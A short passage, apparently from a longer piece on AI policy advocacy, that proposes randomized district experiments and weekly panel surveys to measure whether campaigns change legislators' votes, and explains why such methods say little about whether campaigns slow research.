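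Researchers could measure the effect of future campaigns more directly. They could choose legislative districts at random, run a campaign in half of them, and compare how many voters contacted their representatives and how those representatives later voted. To separate the effect of a campaign from that of an incident, they could survey the same people every week and compare their opinions before and after each event. These experiments could show whether campaigns win votes for a law. They would be much less useful for measuring whether a campaign slowed research, because a handful of companies do most of the research and people in every district hear about the same models.
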